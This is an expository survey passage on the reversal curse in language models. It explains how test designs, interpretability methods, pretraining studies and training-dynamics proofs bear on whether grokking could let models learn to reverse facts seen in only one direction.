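# Grokking and how language models learn to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction

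## Facts, their reverses, and grokking

The reversal curse occurs when a language model learns a fact in one direction but fails to answer questions about it in the other. A model trained on "Tom's wife is Mary" will usually complete that sentence correctly, but give a wrong name when asked for Mary's husband. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* after finding it in models they had trained on facts about invented celebrities. Grokking, observed mostly in small neural networks, occurs when a network fits its training examples early but stays bad at unseen examples for a long time before becoming good at them.

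Grokking and fact reversal both involve learning rules. A training set that states thousands of marriages from both sides contains ample evidence that "husband" is the inverse of "wife". If a network learns that rule late, as grokking networks do with arithmetic, some reported failures to reverse facts may have occurred only because training ended too soon. Whether this is so depends a good deal on the training data and the test questions.

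### A fact and its reverse

Tom and Mary are an invented couple. Experimenters prefer invented people because no earlier text can have linked them. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, so "Tom's wife is Mary" becomes (Tom, wife, Mary). Its reverse, (Mary, husband, Tom), gives the same information starting from Mary. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, write a fact as (e₁, r, e₂) and its reverse as (e₂, r⁻¹, e₁), where r⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation r. They use only one-to-one relations, so every question has one right answer. "Child" is not one-to-one, since a question asking for the child of a mother of three would have three right answers.

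Much of the literature abbreviates a fact and its reverse to "A is B" and "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is misleading, because swapping two names does not always give a valid reverse. For example, swapping the names in "Tom's wife is Mary" gives "Mary's wife is Tom", which is false.

A reversed question can also differ from the training sentence in the order of the names, the relation word, or both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates these differences using fathers and sons, and the same distinction applies to the couple. "Whose wife is Mary?" keeps the word "wife" but gives Mary and asks for Tom. "Tom is the husband of whom?" changes the word but keeps the order. "Who is Mary's husband?" changes both, so a model could fail on it for either reason.

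A one-direction fact is one whose reverse never appears in training. If the training text contains both "Ann's husband is Paul" and "Paul's wife is Ann", those two sentences form a two-direction pair.

### What a language model computes and where it keeps facts

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. An internal state is the vector at one position after one layer. The largest GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, states of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog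 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

Layers add to a state; they do not replace it. If h is the state entering layer ℓ and F is what that layer computes, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

After the last layer the network multiplies the state by an output matrix, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Next-token prediction is the usual way to train such a network. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. On "Tom's wife is Mary", this raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom's wife is". The sentence also trains the probability of "Tom" with no tokens before it, but never the probability of "Tom" after "Mary's husband is". Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point to this asymmetry as one cause of the curse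 in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*.

Many training runs add weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. In its simplest form each step changes a weight w to

w − η(g + λw),

where η is the step size, g is the gradient (the slope of the training error with respect to that weight) and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight that the training examples need keeps getting pushed back up, while one that contributes nothing fades. Between two solutions that fit the data equally well, weight decay therefore favours the one with smaller weights. That could matter for reversal if one rule for all couples costs less weight than a separate entry for each of them.

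The weights stay fixed once training ends, so whatever they hold about Tom is there for every later question. The prompt is the text that the model receives along with the question. Attention can reach it directly, but it doesn't change the weights. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) use the example of Plato as the teacher of Aristotle to describe four combinations, in which the question runs forward or in reverse and the fact is in the prompt or only in the weights. They predict success in all of them except a reversed question about a fact that is only in the weights. Asking who Mary's husband is without giving the fact in the prompt is an example of this exception.

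### Three ways to test reversal

Experiments that all go by the name of reversal tests can differ in the training text, in the prompt, or in both.

| Test | Training text on Tom and Mary | Training text on other couples | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only | "Tom's wife is Mary" | One direction only | "Mary's husband is" |
| Held-out-reverse | "Tom's wife is Mary" | Many couples in both directions | "Mary's husband is" |
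| In-prompt | None needed | Any | "Tom's wife is Mary. Mary's husband is" |

In the forward-only test, a network starts from random weights and trains only on sentences like "Tom's wife is Mary". The word "husband" never occurs, so no learner could recover its meaning from that text, and a wrong answer about Mary's husband is hardly a defect. Adding "husband" sentences about other couples, each still in one direction, does not help, because nothing in the text shows that "wife" and "husband" describe the same relationship from opposite sides. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained only on forward facts scores the right reverse answer no higher than any wrong one.

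The distinction is less clear for pretrained models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new facts, and that model has already trained on a vast amount of text about real couples, with either partner named first. Wang and Sun consider that text more than enough to teach the rules of inversion. Berglund and colleagues also mixed thirty facts in both orders into their fine-tuning data. They trained the model on the tested facts in only one direction, but it had evidence for a reversal rule, most of it in pretraining text that they could not inspect.

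In the held-out-reverse test, the experimenter controls that evidence. Wang and Sun have perhaps the cleanest design. They create two separate sets of entities, in a ratio of five to three, and six pairs of inverse relations. Training includes every fact about the larger set in both directions. For the smaller set, it includes one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and the reverse goes into the test. The network never sees a fact about these entities in both directions, so any ability to reverse those facts must carry over from other entities. Lampinen and colleagues, in *Latent learning*, hold out individual facts instead of separating entities. Their network trains on 20,000 forward facts about 1,000 entities and 19,800 of the reverses, which leaves 200 to test.

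Only this kind of test can show that a network learned a rule and then applied it to stored facts. The network can learn the rule from the pairs it sees in both directions. The missing reverse is not in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised it, and the forward fact is not in the prompt, so the network has to get it from its weights. The forward-only test has no two-direction pairs, and the in-prompt test includes the forward fact in the prompt.

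Even so, a correct answer doesn't always show that a model has reversed a fact, because it may have inferred the answer from related facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found some above-chance reversal after ordinary fine-tuning when the facts were part of a larger body of related knowledge. They suggest that a model trained on "birds include eagles" may reach "eagles are a type of bird" partly because other sentences describe eagles as having wings. Randomly pairing invented names removes such clues. In the invented families of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, the model can infer that B is C's father from the stored facts that C is B's son and B is A's husband. It needs to reverse the first fact and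 use the second to establish that B is a man.

The in-prompt test is much easier for most models. In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-3 models of four sizes passed it between 97% and 100% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues saw nearly perfect reversal even with an entire dataset of invented celebrities in the prompt, so the success can't be explained only by models copying the one other name, which would be enough when the prompt contains a single sentence. The test shows that a model can handle the inverse relation when the fact is in the prompt. Small models don't automatically have this ability. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gives a GPT-2-style model "The son of Michael is John" and asks it to complete "The father of John is", and finds that a different architecture improves much faster on such reversed prompts.

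### Scoring the answers

Accuracy counts a question as right only if the correct name comes first. Some reversal experiments instead report mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives partial credit. The model ranks all candidate answers by probability, each question's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and the MRR is the average of these scores. If the correct name comes first, second and tenth on three questions, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or about 0.53, while accuracy is 1/3, or about 0.33.

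The measure has been used to evaluate search engines. NIST's *Question Answering Track*, a competition run by the US standards agency, used it to grade ranked lists of up to five answers to 200 factual questions. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could mean that every right answer came second, giving an accuracy of zero, or that half came first and the rest were far down the list. With 1,000 candidates, a random ordering would score below 0.01, so even a modest MRR can show that the network has learned something.

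### Grokking as two curves

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, based on work done at OpenAI. They took the word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the blanks of an arithmetic table. The best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network trained on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves showed that 5 comes after 4.

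Accuracy on the training half became close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

In grokking, training accuracy rises early and test accuracy rises late. When the two rise together, the network has generalised without grokking, which is mostly what Power and colleagues saw when they trained on larger shares of a table. For some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, test accuracy never rose within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the entries in training. Networks take longer to generalise when they have less data. For a table of ways to reorder five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries in training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

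Weight decay helped more than almost anything else they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. They left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin, so it speeds up grokking but isn't strictly required. *Omnigrok* (2022) later produced grokking on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, using a somewhat unusual training set-up, though the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic.

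Researchers often describe the change in terms of circuits. A circuit is the set of internal states and connections in a network that carries out a particular computation. A memorising circuit stores each training answer separately, so it can't fill in a blank cell. A generalising circuit computes answers by a rule, which lets it fill in the blank cells too. Researchers have since recovered a working algorithm of this kind from networks trained on modular addition.

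For marriages, the early curve would be accuracy on the facts in training, and the late curve would be accuracy on the held-out reverses. The parallel is inexact because a blank cell in the division table follows from the rule and the two numbers in the question, but no rule alone gives Mary's husband, since the experimenter paired the names at random. The network needs both the reversal rule and a way to get from "Mary" to a fact it learned about Tom. Late success in arithmetic is therefore a reason to train longer before calling reversal impossible, but only weak evidence that reversal will come. Wang and Sun trained their networks for three million steps and report the best score from any point in training.

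### Looking inside the network

Accuracy curves date a change in behaviour but cannot say which circuit produced it. For that, researchers examine the internal states.

The logit lens, introduced in *interpreting GPT*, takes a state from a middle layer and applies the network's final output step to it, skipping the remaining layers. If "Tom" tops the resulting list of predicted next words halfway through the network for the prompt "Mary's husband is", the answer can already be read at that depth. Failing to find "Tom" is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because a state can hold information in a form that the output step cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the input token in more than half the layers, and that on others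 it systematically favoured certain words.

Causal tracing changes a network's internal states to see how its answer changes. An experimenter runs the network on "Ann's husband is", saves one internal state, and substitutes it for the matching state when running the network on "Mary's husband is". If the answer switches from Tom (Mary's husband) to Paul (Ann's), that state carries something that decides the answer, which observing the states without changing them could not establish. The method does not reveal what the state encodes, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the same information also reaches the answer by another path.

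A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that an experimenter fits to internal states to test whether they hold some chosen piece of information, such as who is married to whom. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, because probes can rely on features that play no part in the network's performance, as Belrose and colleagues note. The score also needs a sensible baseline. In the families of Kim and colleagues, a probe that read only the surname and the relation, and ignored the person, would still pick the right relative a third of the time. It is just as easy to read too much into a probe's failure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fitted a linear probe to tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. In one type of model, the probe did no better than chance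 when the other fact was unrelated. They conclude that those states contain no simple linear signature of reversal, but leave open the possibility of a nonlinear one.

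## Tests on pretrained language models

Three research groups independently reported the reversal curse in August and September 2023. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts, a group at Anthropic estimated how much individual training sentences affect a model's predictions, and two researchers trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models are now old and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experimental designs still matter because they determine what can be concluded from a model's failure to reverse a fact.

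### Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random to create fictional celebrities. Thirty celebrities appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 3,600 short documents, with thirty paraphrases of each fact in each order used. The test prompts used wordings that were not in the training data.

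On facts it had seen with the description first, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. On facts it had seen with the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When prompted in the untrained direction, it scored 0.1% on the description-first facts and 0.0% on the name-first facts.

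A model could score zero and still have learned something, if the correct name had become more probable without becoming the most probable. To check, the researchers compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data, in three runs at each of four model sizes. None of the twelve runs showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Increasing the model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters made no visible difference, and neither did using a larger dataset or switching to Llama-1, a model from Meta.

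Thirty facts in both orders are not much evidence for a rule, but a less cited experiment in the same paper supplied far more. It used 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, written as instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. In one version, the instructions gave the answer before the question. For 1,000 of the pairs, training also included the plain question followed by its answer, so the model saw them in both orders. The other 100 appeared only as instructions and served as the test. This is in effect a held-out-reverse test on a pretrained model. Llama-1 models with up to 30 billion parameters scored below 7%, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to lucky guesses among related answers. The same models scored above 80% when the instructions gave the question first.

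These training runs were short by the standards of grokking. The instruction experiment used twenty passes through its data, and the hyperparameter search on the smallest GPT-3 used ten. The network that Power and colleagues trained on division needed about a hundred times as many steps to begin improving on unseen entries as it needed to fit the seen ones. The lack of improvement after twenty passes is therefore weak evidence about what might happen after two thousand.

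### Which training sentences matter

Fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial sentences may not resemble pretraining, where a model acquires most of its facts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked at pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change if one more sequence joined its training data. For a query q (a prompt with its completion) and a training sequence m, the estimated change in log p(q) is

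(1/N) ∇log p(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇log p(m),

where N is the number of training sequences and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the weights. The matrix G corrects for the fact that the model's output responds more strongly to some weight changes than to others. If a weight change that makes m more probable also makes q more probable, the influence is positive. For the couple in the running example, the method would estimate how much training on "Tom's wife is Mary" raises the probability of "Tom" after "Mary's husband is".

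They invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and used a query sentence that gives his office before his name. Training sentences in that order had high influence even when reworded. Influence dropped sharply when the name came first. The remaining influence did not change when they deleted the office from the training sentence, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

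The same thing happened with translation. When a query gave English text followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential training passages mostly put English first too. Swapping the two halves of a passage generally cut its influence by at least a factor of ten. In one example printed in full, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer processes input words from the lowest layers upwards, but has to work out the exact next word in the top layers. What it learns about "Tom" as an input would then be stored in different weights from what it learns about "Tom" as an output, so changing one set would not change the other. Later proofs for simplified transformers support this kind of argument.

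The method is seriously limited for studying grokking because it estimates the effect of a small change around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and the large-scale rearrangements seen in grokking, and they leave open that a model could learn to generalise across word order through such changes. Their evidence therefore shows that training on one more forward sentence does almost nothing to help the current model answer the reverse question, but it doesn't rule out that further training could change that.

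### Searching biographies backwards

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated all of their training data so that they would know what the models had seen. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For half of the people, training also included questions that gave some of these details and asked for the name. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

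The models trained on reverse questions about 50,000 people, but their accuracy on questions about the other people was close to zero. It stayed near zero when the question listed all six details and asked only for a first name, when every person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, and when the biographies and questions were mixed together from the start of training. Larger models trained on up to fifty times as many people did no better. Accuracy rose only when the biographies put some details before the name, so the questions no longer reversed the training order.

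This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning results, because the models had plenty of examples of the reversed task and their training data was fully known. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that left-to-right language models cannot do inverse search, however they are trained. The experiments don't prove this. Models of several sizes failed with many arrangements of the data, but an untested arrangement might work.

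### Stored, but out of reach

A model that cannot name Mary's husband may have no usable trace of the marriage, or it may have one that the question fails to bring up. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, tried to separate the two with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund's name-first and description-first celebrities, then asked about each fact both openly and with four options. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. For open questions the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. These are the results for Llama-3 with eight billion parameters:

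| Order in training | Question gives | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |

In the second row, offering multiple choices seems to fix the problem. The model almost never produced the name on its own, but it picked the right name from four options more than 75% of the time. The third row is stranger, because the model could answer the open question but did little better than guessing when the answer was among the options.

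Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to the models' tendency to start recall from names. When they told models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually had a name as its subject, even if the question had given a description. For the larger Llama-2 they tested, this happened in 94.6% of the questions that described name-first celebrities. Starting from names works when training put the name first, because the model can recall the description that followed each of the four names and compare it with the question. It fails with description-first facts, because the model can't recall the descriptions from the names. In one example, the model was asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies". It wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him, although the right answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was among the options.

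They interpret the curse as a problem of recall, and argue that the models understand that the name and the description belong together. The results support the first claim, since the fact is in the weights and the model can use it to answer a reversed question when the prompt supplies the name. But the results in the second row don't require a stored reverse fact, or even a rule for reversing. Multiple choice lets the model check each option against the facts it learned in the forward direction, so if "Tom" is an option, it needs only "Tom's wife is Mary" to pick him.

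Lin and colleagues also checked for grokking, which few other studies in this literature do. They trained on the description-first facts alone for 20 passes instead of 3, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed at about the level of guessing. The test was weak because the run was less than seven times the normal length and its data contained no celebrity described in both orders, so the model could not learn a reversal rule from the new facts.

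### Tests from 2026

The published scores for GPT-3, GPT-4 and the early Llama models do not directly measure how the leading models of late 2026 perform. In a narrower study this year, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared training methods on four reversal benchmarks and found that success depended on training the model to predict the name that answers the reversed question. Next-token prediction on "Tom's wife is Mary" does not train the model to predict "Tom" from "Mary".

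In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested five open models with up to about eight billion parameters. They used 5,457 sentences and 27 relations that have an inverse, such as "child" and "father". Each prompt contained a sentence, asked for the relation from one of its entities to the other, and offered the right relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. On sentences from the FewRel collection, the average score was 35.0 in one direction and 54.1 in the other. On sentences from TekGen, the scores were nearly equal, at 56.4 and 54.6. When the researchers replaced the names in the TekGen sentences with "XXX" and "YYY", the scores moved apart to 59.9 and 47.0.

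The prompts' wording may explain some of this. The worked example, about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, labels the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr" as "child", as in "Aage is the child of Niels Bohr". But some of the prompts define "child" to mean that the subject has the object as a child, and by that definition the answer should be "father". When the prompt had no definitions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9% and 2.7% in the two directions on FewRel, far worse than guessing among three options. A model that consistently interpreted the question in the opposite direction would score this low, but so would one that ignored the answer format.

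Efeoglu and Paschke included the sentence in the prompt, so they measured how well small models read the direction of a relation from a text, not whether the models can reverse a fact stored in their weights.

### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

All of these tests use models that have finished training. If large models grok, the better question might be when to test them. But grokking experiments repeat a small training set thousands of times, while pretraining goes through an enormous amount of text roughly once, so it is not obvious that the term "grokking" applies to pretraining.

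Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. They used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at evenly spaced points in training, and 10,000 training passages from each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorised from the step at which its training error fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and ran standard benchmarks on it.

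Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised much of the related text, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. The model memorised different groups of passages at different times, and when it memorised a group later, accuracy on similar benchmark questions tended to take longer to rise. Li and colleagues call this staggered pattern local grokking.

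They also recorded which experts each passage passed through. After the training error on a group of passages had levelled off, the routes of different passages grew more alike. This similarity tracked benchmark accuracy closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 in absolute value across the four domains, while training error tracked accuracy poorly. But the correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints. Two quantities that both drift steadily during training will also correlate even if they are unrelated.

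Whether this is grokking depends on what "memorised" means. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a single pass through the training data, the error on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. They also focused on benchmark questions that the model eventually answered correctly and sorted them by when that happened, which accounts for some of the sharpness in their curves.

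Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether the delay arises in pretraining, and that the OLMoE study had no validation set in the usual sense. They built a substitute from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the same sentence with "this sketches". They counted a pair as seen from the start if the phrase that decides between the two sentences appeared word for word anywhere in the full run's training text, and as unseen otherwise. The models were tiny, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and were trained for 2,000 steps.

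Accuracy reached 80% on seen pairs before unseen ones. In the 60-million-parameter models, the gap ranged from 100 to 900 steps for five of the six kinds of grammar that passed the selection rules. Random splits of the same sizes did not produce this gap. However, they don't rule out word frequency as the explanation, because phrases found on the web tend to consist of more common words, which a model handles better early in training.

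These two studies provide some evidence that parts of what a language model learns in pretraining generalise late. However, the delays are short compared with those in arithmetic, and neither study involved reversing facts. Grammar is also an easier case, because a model that has learned how "this" agrees with a noun can apply the rule to any noun it has seen, without having to recall a stored fact.

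### What the pretraining data contained

The best-known demonstration of the curse is also the hardest to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named one correctly 79% of the time. For each of the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, they then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child. It named the celebrity 33% of the time, even though they counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts was right. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Allen-Zhu and Li found a wider gap with sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, where GPT-4 gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

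Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion from this tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on. They guess that the web has far more text that goes from the celebrity to the parent than the other way. They also kept only the pairs where GPT-4 had already got the parent right, which biases the comparison. Some of the failures may have been refusals, if OpenAI had trained the model not to give out information about private people. Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry, so refusals probably don't explain the whole gap.

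A correct answer would be no easier to interpret. If some web page says "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", a model can learn that sentence as a forward fact, without reversing anything. Berglund's paper contains the sentence, so a newer model that answers correctly may have learned to reverse facts, or it may have trained on the paper or another discussion of the reversal curse. A model that writes out its reasoning can also reach the answer through steps that all run forwards. Allen-Zhu and Li observed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the text that goes with the new number.

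Using invented celebrities ensures that the model did not see the tested facts in pretraining, but the model still starts fine-tuning with whatever it learned about reversal from other facts. When GPT-3 failed to reverse the fact about Daphne Barrington, it may never have learned a general rule, or it may have learned one that did not extend to facts added in a few passes of fine-tuning, and its scores would be the same in either case. Researchers also cannot plot a grokking curve for reversal in such a model, because that requires a set of facts known to have appeared in only one direction.

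If a model's training data is public, a search of that data could approximate such a set. Berglund and colleagues propose using existing lists of where each person or thing is mentioned in the training text of two open models, GPT-J and BLOOM, to find information that occurs in only one order. The search would have to find every paraphrase and every indirect link, such as a page on Mary that mentions a wedding and a page on the wedding that mentions Tom.

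## What theory says about learning one direction

Tests on finished models do not show whether longer training, or more pairs seen in both directions, would have produced reversal. For a small enough network, researchers can settle the question mathematically by tracking how each training step changes each weight. These networks are far simpler than the models in the previous section, so a proof about them can identify only a possible cause of the reversal curse in large models.

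### Weights that grow in one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, begin with almost the simplest language model there could be. It reads one token and predicts the next, with no relation word in between. Each token has a fixed random vector, and a single matrix Θ holds everything the model learns. The score for token y after token x is

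score(y | x) = xᵀΘy,

and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose for a moment that every token's vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The score for "Mary" after "Tom" is then one entry of Θ, in Tom's row and Mary's column. Training on "Tom Mary" raises that entry. The score for "Tom" after "Mary" is a different entry, in Mary's row and Tom's column, and the training example doesn't touch it.

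Random vectors overlap slightly, so a change meant for one entry leaks into others. The first theorem limits the leak. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. If L is the training loss (the average of −log p over the right answers) and L_rev is the loss on the missing order, then for any ε between 0 and 1, vectors with enough dimensions almost always guarantee

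L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t. With ε = 0.01, training could shrink its own loss to a millionth of the starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 87% of what it was. The same bound holds for a model that starts from pretrained weights, as long as its predictions on the new pairs begin near chance.

Their second model is a one-layer transformer that reads sentences of three tokens, such as "Tom wife Mary" and "Mary husband Tom". Some couples appear in both directions and others in one, so this is a held-out-reverse test. Zhu and colleagues start all the effective weights at zero, do not let the last token of the prompt attend to itself, and merge the embedding, value and output matrices into one matrix Y whose entries can move freely. With a two-token prompt, only the first token is left to attend to. The probability of answer z after name x and relation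 r becomes

p(z | x, r) = exp(Y_xz) / Σ exp(Y_xz′),

where the sum runs over every token z′ in the vocabulary. A training step on "Tom wife Mary" changes only Tom's row of Y. It raises Mary's entry there and lowers the rest a little. If Mary never comes first in a training sentence, her row stays at zero and the model gives every token the same probability, 1/M for a vocabulary of M tokens. They prove that the probability of each trained answer approaches 1 while that of each held-out reverse never exceeds 1/M.

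This result implies that grokking cannot teach the model the reversed fact here. Mary's row never receives a gradient, so training longer does not change it. Adding other couples in both directions fills in only those couples' rows. Weight decay has no effect on Mary's row either, because the row is already zero.

But the right-hand side of the formula does not include the relation r. The model therefore makes the same prediction after "Tom wife" as after "Tom husband", and cannot represent the rule that one relation is the inverse of the other, whatever data it is trained on. The proof shows why a lookup table filled in for one direction stays empty for the other, but it does not cover what a network might learn if its predictions could depend on the relation word.

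To test a larger network, Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers on 200 couples, 140 of them in both directions and the other 60 in only one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models knew the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 held-out reverses. The researchers then gave the network single names and recorded its score for every possible partner. The correct partner's score stood out for every direction in the training data and was close to zero for the held-out directions. The training ran far longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but 140 couples are few examples from which to learn a general rule about reversal.

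A loss that trains both directions from each sentence could build in symmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would also train a model on "tall is John" whenever the training data contained "John is tall".

### Which tokens a model learns to predict

The missing gradient does not depend on having only one layer. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace it to the training objective, which Lv and colleagues had already named as part of the cause. Their argument needs only the chain rule of probability. For a text of two tokens, "Tom" and then "Mary",

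log p(Tom, Mary) = log p(Tom) + log p(Mary | Tom) = log p(Mary) + log p(Tom | Mary).

Both expansions hold for any probability distribution. Next-token training raises the two terms of the first expansion, but a network computes the terms of the second in separate runs with different input, and nothing in training makes the two sums agree. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders (D × (D−1) × … × 1), and next-token prediction covers only one. Kitouni and colleagues define the factorisation curse as a model's failure to give the same joint probability under a different order, and treat the reversal curse as a special case.

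A network can fail to name a woman's husband even when its forward predictions imply the answer. Suppose it has learned a thousand couples perfectly, but only from husband to wife. At the start of a sentence it gives each husband a probability of 1/1000, and after each husband's name it gives the right wife a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, Tom then has probability 1 given Mary, because no other man leads to her. But getting this answer from the forward predictions would require running the network on every man's name and comparing the results. The multiple-choice questions of Lin and colleagues allowed something close to this. A direct question about Mary's husband triggers a single, different computation, which training never corrected.

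When a name spans several tokens, training on text with all its tokens reversed would teach a model to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but a reversed question needs "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". BERT's training method, which hides a fixed 15% of tokens and trains the model to restore them, also has trouble with long names, because part of the name usually stays visible and makes the rest easy to guess.

In tests on pairs of arbitrary token strings, with some backward queries included in training, models trained on next-token prediction scored 0% on the held-out backward queries. Models trained with a varying share of the tokens hidden scored 100%. On invented biographies, the second method reached 68% in the backward direction and was still improving long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%. Next-token training also did poorly on backward questions about real text. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned this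 way on Wikipedia passages, scored 21% on forward questions and about 5% on backward ones, roughly the same backward score as before fine-tuning.

The argument shows that next-token prediction does not require a model to learn the right value of p(Tom | Mary), but the model may still learn it. Grokking networks eventually fill in the blank cells of a division table, even though no training example requires them to. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and only some of them would reverse facts. Whether a model reverses facts depends on which setting gradient descent reaches.

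### The preference for a small nuclear norm

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) take up that question in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. Their model is again a one-layer transformer, and its prompt consists of a name s and a relation r. They fix the attention at one half for each of the two tokens and train only an output matrix W_O and a value matrix W_V. With W = W_O W_Vᵀ, and z_s and z_r as the vectors for the name and the relation, the scores for all possible answers are

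½ W z_s + ½ W z_r.

Unlike the transformer of Zhu and colleagues, this one does use the relation.

After the model ranks every training answer first, it can still lower its loss by making all its weights larger, which widens the gaps between scores. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions settle. An answer's margin is its score minus that of a wrong answer. For this kind of model, the proportions approach those of a W with the smallest nuclear norm that still allows every training margin to be at least 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along each of several perpendicular directions. It tends to be small when a few shared patterns make up the whole matrix. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because no term in the loss rewards it directly.

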